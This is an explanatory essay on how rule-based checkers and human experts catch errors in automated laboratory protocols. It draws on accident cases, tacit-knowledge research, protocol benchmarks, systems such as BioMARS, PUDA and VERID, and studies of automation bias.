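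A new rule can also fail because it rests on the wrong explanation of an accident. A developer who accepted the fire department's account of the Hawaii explosion would probably have written a rule requiring a gauge certified for flammable gas. If the investigators were right, that rule would have left the real ignition source in place. A rule against storing the mixture would have prevented the explosion under either explanation. Broad rules like this prevent more accidents, but they are also more likely to flag harmless work.

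Fixing faults one by one also tends to bring smaller gains over time, because common faults show up quickly and people fix them early. Butler and Finelli give figures for a program that researchers repeatedly tested and repaired. It failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 0.26% after the third, and 0.08% after the sixth. At that final rate, the next failure would take about 1,300 inputs to appear on average, and rarer faults would take longer.

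When there are many rare hazards, adding rules after accidents could reduce risk slowly from the start. If 1,000 kinds of accident each had a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any run, together they would cause about one accident per 1,000 runs. Even if every accident immediately led to a perfect rule that kept its kind from recurring, after 100,000 runs there would have been about 95 accidents and 95 new rules, but the accident rate would have fallen by less than 10%.

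A laboratory with 1,000 runs a year would need a century to complete 100,000 runs. A thousand such laboratories that shared every accident would complete a million runs in a year and reduce the accident rate by 63%. That is a strong argument for a shared register, although about 632 accidents would have to happen before the rate fell that far.

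## What human experts add, and where they fail too

Learning from accidents is a slow and painful way to find missing rules. Experienced researchers already know about many hazards that no checker has a rule for, so most automated laboratories keep a person in the process to write the rules, approve the protocol or respond to the checker's flags. But experts cannot put everything they know into words, and in one test they missed more than half the errors in written protocols.

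### Knowledge that stays unwritten

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of this problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

Writing down the rule behind a skill doesn't always help people learn it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists unknowingly follow to stay upright: for a given lean, they steer a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it would not help a beginner, but a machine could use it directly. Software may therefore be able to do things that people learn only through practice, if somebody has worked out the rule or supplied enough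 examples.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the same problem in laboratories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser that looked simple to build, and groups in other countries tried to copy it. Collins interviewed the scientists for *The TEA Set* (1974) and found nobody who had built a working laser from written instructions alone. Advice from someone who had never built one was not enough either. The groups that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some groups failed even with that help.

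Scientists who built working lasers did not always know what they were doing right. One of the leads had to be short, and those who copied the layout of a working laser got this right by accident, before anyone had realised that the length mattered. Once people understood the reason, the requirement became a maximum length, which is among the easiest kinds of rule to check.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins listed several reasons why such knowledge fails to spread. Scientists may keep a trick to themselves, or take for granted a detail that a newcomer would never think to ask about. Some techniques are easy to demonstrate but hard to describe. Other details matter but nobody has noticed that they do, as with the laser's lead. People also have skills, such as speaking grammatically, that they can't explain. A developer who wants rules for a checker can recover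 some of this knowledge by asking good questions, but interviews won't reveal details whose importance nobody has noticed.

Scientists still can't always repeat an experiment from a written procedure. In an interview with GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, the Stanford researcher Le Cong cites a 2016 survey of about 1,500 scientists, in which around 70% had failed to replicate someone else's experiment and about half had failed to replicate one of their own. These figures count scientists who had failed at least once, not the share of attempts that failed, and missing know-how is only one possible cause.

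### Five jobs around a checker

"Human oversight" can refer to several different jobs, and they do not all need an expert:

| Job | Tacit knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and ranking rules | Often needed, to see which details matter | Needed when sources conflict |
| Filling gaps in a procedure | Sometimes needed, though many gaps have a conventional answer | Rarely needed |
| Judging flags | Depends on the flag | Needed to stop or release a run |
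| Noticing what no rule mentions | Usually needed | Needed only to act on it |
| Accepting responsibility for a run | Not needed | Needed |

When Wattoo and colleagues let researchers' advice override the rules they had mined from RABIT's command records, they relied on both the researchers' experience and their standing in the laboratory. Judging a checker's warning may take very little experience. Anyone can look up a centrifuge's maximum setting to confirm that a protocol exceeds it, but judging a warning that ten minutes of heating seems short requires some knowledge of how the solid dissolves.

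Experts rely most on experience when they notice problems that no rule covers. For example, PRISM had passed a simulated protocol before a researcher noticed that the protocol left the seal on a plate.

A person needs only authority to accept responsibility for an experiment. Under the US laboratory standard, an employer can name anyone to approve a hazardous operation, and the approval is valid even if that person has never done the experiment. AI developers also leave it to their customers to find an expert. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) rules out autonomous high-stakes decisions in areas such as safety-critical systems without human oversight and validation by an expert in the field.

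It can be dangerous when one person knows about a hazard and another has the authority to stop the work. In Hawaii, the researcher reported the warning signs to her supervisor, but the work continued.

### Can software fill the gaps?

People who write protocols for other people leave out many details. "Stir the mixture at room temperature" relies on the reader to choose a temperature between 20 and 25 °C. "Centrifuge the sample after adding the enzyme" omits the speed and time, and a reader may not notice. Shi, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, tested whether software could supply such details as well as experienced researchers.

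The test set had 75 published experiments with 1,166 steps, in chemistry, genetics, medicine, bioengineering and ecology. (The paper's counts for the five fields add up to 85, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.) Each field had a group of seven experts, all with at least a master's degree and six years of practical experience. They translated the protocols into a structured format, filled in missing details and settled their differences in a workshop.

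Shi and colleagues then measured how closely the software's output matched the experts' version. They compared individual fields instead of whole sentences, so that "hot water" and "cold water" would count as a real difference. The software averaged above 85% on every measure.

The paper's abstract describes this as performance "at par" with human experts, while the results section says that the software "approaches" their level. The second description is safer because the experts had already agreed on a single version, so the score does not show how well one expert working alone would have matched it. Two competent experts might overlap by 85% or by 95%. The score also compares only texts, and a value that experts agree on can still spoil an experiment.

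The comparison was more decisive on cost than on score. The software used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, and running it on all 75 protocols cost about $17. That would have bought 45 minutes of one expert's time at the rate Shi and colleagues paid.

The software and the experts also made different mistakes. In long sentences, the software sometimes attached a setting to the wrong action, and it relied too much on neighbouring sentences, while the experts considered the whole experiment. But the experts had trouble outside their own specialities, where they guessed from context or carried over habits from familiar work. They also relied mostly on experience to judge whether a container was large enough, while the software added up the volumes at every step, so a checker is a better choice than an expert for that task.

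Later results suggest that software is still poor at restoring details missing from the text. LabCompiler scored only 35 out of 100 when repairing vague instructions. A system can instead leave the gap open. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BioMARS 2.0*, their paper on a robotic biology laboratory, where language models turned 119 protocol steps into robot actions. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system scored 96 out of 100 for handling unknown information, for example by leaving an unspecified volume blank. It scored only 72 for details that the source did give, and in one case it chose the wrong liquid for feeding cells. The two scores cover different, overlapping sets of steps, but they suggest that a reviewer should check the filled fields as well as the blank ones.

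### Finding mistakes on paper

BioLP-Bench, a test that Ivanov published in 2024, measures how well readers can spot a mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes. It covers 11 biological techniques. Readers answer in their own words, and a language model grades the answers.

Most published scores come from reports on AI risk, because a model that can troubleshoot experiments might also help someone misuse biology. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 45.1% for one model and 38.4% for human experts. In the third quarter of 2025, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, by Concordia AI, which monitors AI risks, listed four models that did better than the experts, including OpenAI's o4-mini.

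However, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives o4-mini only 34%, below the expert average of 38%. The prompt, the model's settings or the model that did the grading could explain the difference, so a gap of a few points between a model and the experts is weak evidence that either is better.

Newer scores are mostly for weaker models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models with downloadable weights, which scored between 12.5% and 25.0%. xAI tested Grok 4.6, but on a different set of protocol questions. The leading models have improved so much since 2025 that they would probably beat the experts comfortably. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%.

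The experts' score may matter more for laboratory safety. If an expert misses 62% of planted errors, two experts whose misses are independent would both miss 38%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 50%. Having two people read each protocol may protect a laboratory much less than its staff think.

The test leaves out much of what makes experts useful, though. Experts taking it cannot look at the equipment, ask who prepared the reagents or notice that a liquid is the wrong colour. The mistakes are planted, and they ruin experiments, so they may have little in common with mistakes that injure people. A single accuracy figure also does not show how often a reader would flag a sound protocol.

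*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) takes its 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols, not from planted errors. *K-Bench* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark, notes that this approach makes the mix of tasks reflect actual practice. However, *BenchBench-Protocol* leaves the debugging of real failed experiments, where tacit knowledge may matter most, to future work.

Every such test also needs experts to decide the right answers. Li and colleagues had five reviewers, with doctorates and about three to five years of laboratory experience, check a sample of LabCompiler's planted errors. The reviewers assessed whether each error was of the stated type and in the stated place, and whether the reference correction made scientific sense. Li and colleagues add that a reference correction is not the only valid one, so a model or a person can disagree with the answer key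 and still be right.

### A limit that nobody wrote down

Unwritten knowledge can itself be a hazard. On 7 January 2010, an explosion in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University badly injured a graduate student, who lost three fingers. The US Chemical Safety Board described the causes in its 2011 report.

The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams for making materials of this kind, but only verbally, and the university had no formal system for telling students about the limit or checking that they kept to it. The injured student and a colleague made about 10 grams, roughly 100 times the limit, so they would have enough for all their tests.

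Anyone could have written this limit down in one line, so it was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. A checker could then have enforced it as easily as the Hein Lab's scripts enforce their 10 mg limit on doses. Without that line, a checker might have passed the procedure, giving the already confident students another reason to trust it. A developer who asked the professors for their safety rules might also have missed the limit if the professors had assumed that everyone knew it.

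The students' experience also misled them. A simple precaution had seemed to make small amounts of the material safe, and they assumed that it would work for a much larger amount. They had learned this mistaken belief through laboratory work, which is how people learn most tacit knowledge.

The Board also found that the university had not consistently recorded earlier incidents or passed on their lessons. A new student could learn about them only by talking to someone who knew about them, and a checker would have had no access to them.

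### Where systems from 2026 put people

BioMARS, the system that Qiu and colleagues describe, requires a person to approve each generated protocol before a laboratory uses it. Researchers also set the goals, the permitted procedures and the safety limits, and they oversee preparation and recovery from errors.

Qiu and colleagues' most interesting use of experts is in judging tissue. Their robot grows retinal organoids, small clumps of cells that resemble a developing retina, and has to identify which ones are growing well. A biologist can often see this at a glance, but writing a rule for it would be difficult. The researchers therefore had three experts review 616 images, then trained software on the images the experts had labelled as clear successes or failures. The software now scores each organoid between 0 and 1, which passes on some of the experts' judgment without anyone having to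 explain it.

The experts found 85 of the images ambiguous, and Qiu and colleagues left these out of the training. This is reasonable, but it means the software learned nothing about the cases that experts find hard. Qiu and colleagues also caution that the score measures how much an organoid looks like a successful one, not whether it works biologically.

PUDA makes human approval optional. Ren and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain a higher-risk action and wait for a person to approve it before moving an instrument, applying a voltage, heating a reactor or using up a sample. Nearly every step of the invented solubility program moves an instrument, heats something or uses up material, so the operator could face half a dozen requests in one short run. Ren and colleagues also say that PUDA does not "certify chemistry safety", which they leave to range checks, interlocks, laboratory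 procedures and human approval.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a synchronised record of each run, including video. Scientists can attach corrections to this record, which the developers hope will capture tacit knowledge in a form that software can use. Their three case studies, which tested VERID with coloured dyes, give some idea of what a person adds.

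In one case, an agent had to dilute dyes by a factor of 2 at each step, but the actual factor was as low as 1.4. The agent suspected poor mixing, which was part of the cause. A human operator watched the video from the side and saw dense dye collecting at the bottom of the wells. Some pipette tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. After the agent changed the height of the tips and the way they mixed, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

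In another case, the agent found the cause without the operator's help. One of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver too little dye. The agent had stirred the dye beforehand with only the other seven, because all eight would not fit in the container. When it left a different channel out of the stirring, the apparent fault moved to that channel. The first channel had delivered the correct amount, while dye clinging to the inside of the other seven tips had added about 41% to what they delivered.

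In the third case, unsupervised agents had to identify mixtures of dyes and write down what they learned, such as not to draw liquid from a nearly empty well because of air bubbles. People rarely write down this kind of bench knowledge. An agent that inherited such lessons and could run several rounds of experiments had an average error score of 58, compared with 307 for its predecessor. But when agents had only one round each, the error score rose slightly, from 142 to 162. There was only one run of each kind, on different mixtures, so luck could explain much of these differences.

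None of these three systems comes with a comparison of the same work with and without a human reviewer. A person helped in the dilution case, but one case is not enough to tell how often a reviewer would help or how often one would approve a bad protocol. VERID's developers leave it to future work to test systematically whether their archive, which would include the scientists' corrections, improves later experiments.

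### Approving too readily

In the GEN interview, Cong worries that people may be "overly trusting" of AI. This is an opinion, but it fits the Notre Dame survey, in which many graduate researchers reported moderate or high trust in models' suggestions. Better evidence comes from other fields.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they sometimes followed its advice when their instruments and training contradicted it.

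Experts can also be misled by incorrect automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

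Suppose a checker and a human reviewer would each miss 20% of faulty protocols on their own. If their misses were independent, 4% of faulty protocols would get past both, but that rises to between 11% and 16% if a pass from the checker influences the reviewer as much as the wrong suggestions influenced the radiologists. These figures are only a rough guide, because reading a protocol is different from reading an X-ray.

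Having experts judge a protocol before they see any label or score can reduce this problem. The biologists who reviewed BioPRM's protocols did not see the labels, so the labels could not sway them. In the evaluation of BioMARS, software proposed a score for each of 376 protocols, and experts reviewed and confirmed the result. This saves a lot of effort, but an expert who sees a suggested score first may drift towards it. Qiu and colleagues state that their confidence intervals do not include uncertainty about the ratings.

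### Expert time

Even a careful reviewer can check only a limited number of protocols. According to the VERID paper, experts' time already limits which protocols a laboratory can automate, because each one needs specialised programming and tuning. Reviewing protocols written by AI agents takes up more of the same experts' time.

How much human review adds depends on what the reviewer looks at. Spending 15 minutes on each of GPT-5's 480 plates would have taken 120 hours, or about five hours a week over the six months. Fifteen minutes would probably have been enough to notice the plate that contained only glucose and ribose. But looking at each of a plate's 384 wells for ten seconds would have taken 64 minutes per plate, or about 20 hours a week.

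Most laboratories will therefore have to choose what their experts review. If experts review only flagged protocols, they will not see dangerous ones that the checker fails to flag. If they review only certain actions, as PUDA allows, they may approve each one without noticing that the combination is dangerous.

Cong suggests telling agents that any action "not explicitly stated in the protocol" needs human approval. This rule takes little of anyone's time, and it would have required a person's approval when Automata's software replanned a run after losing a rack of tubes. But it doesn't protect against a flaw in the protocol itself. If the protocol includes a step that heats a capped vial, the agent can carry it out without asking anyone.
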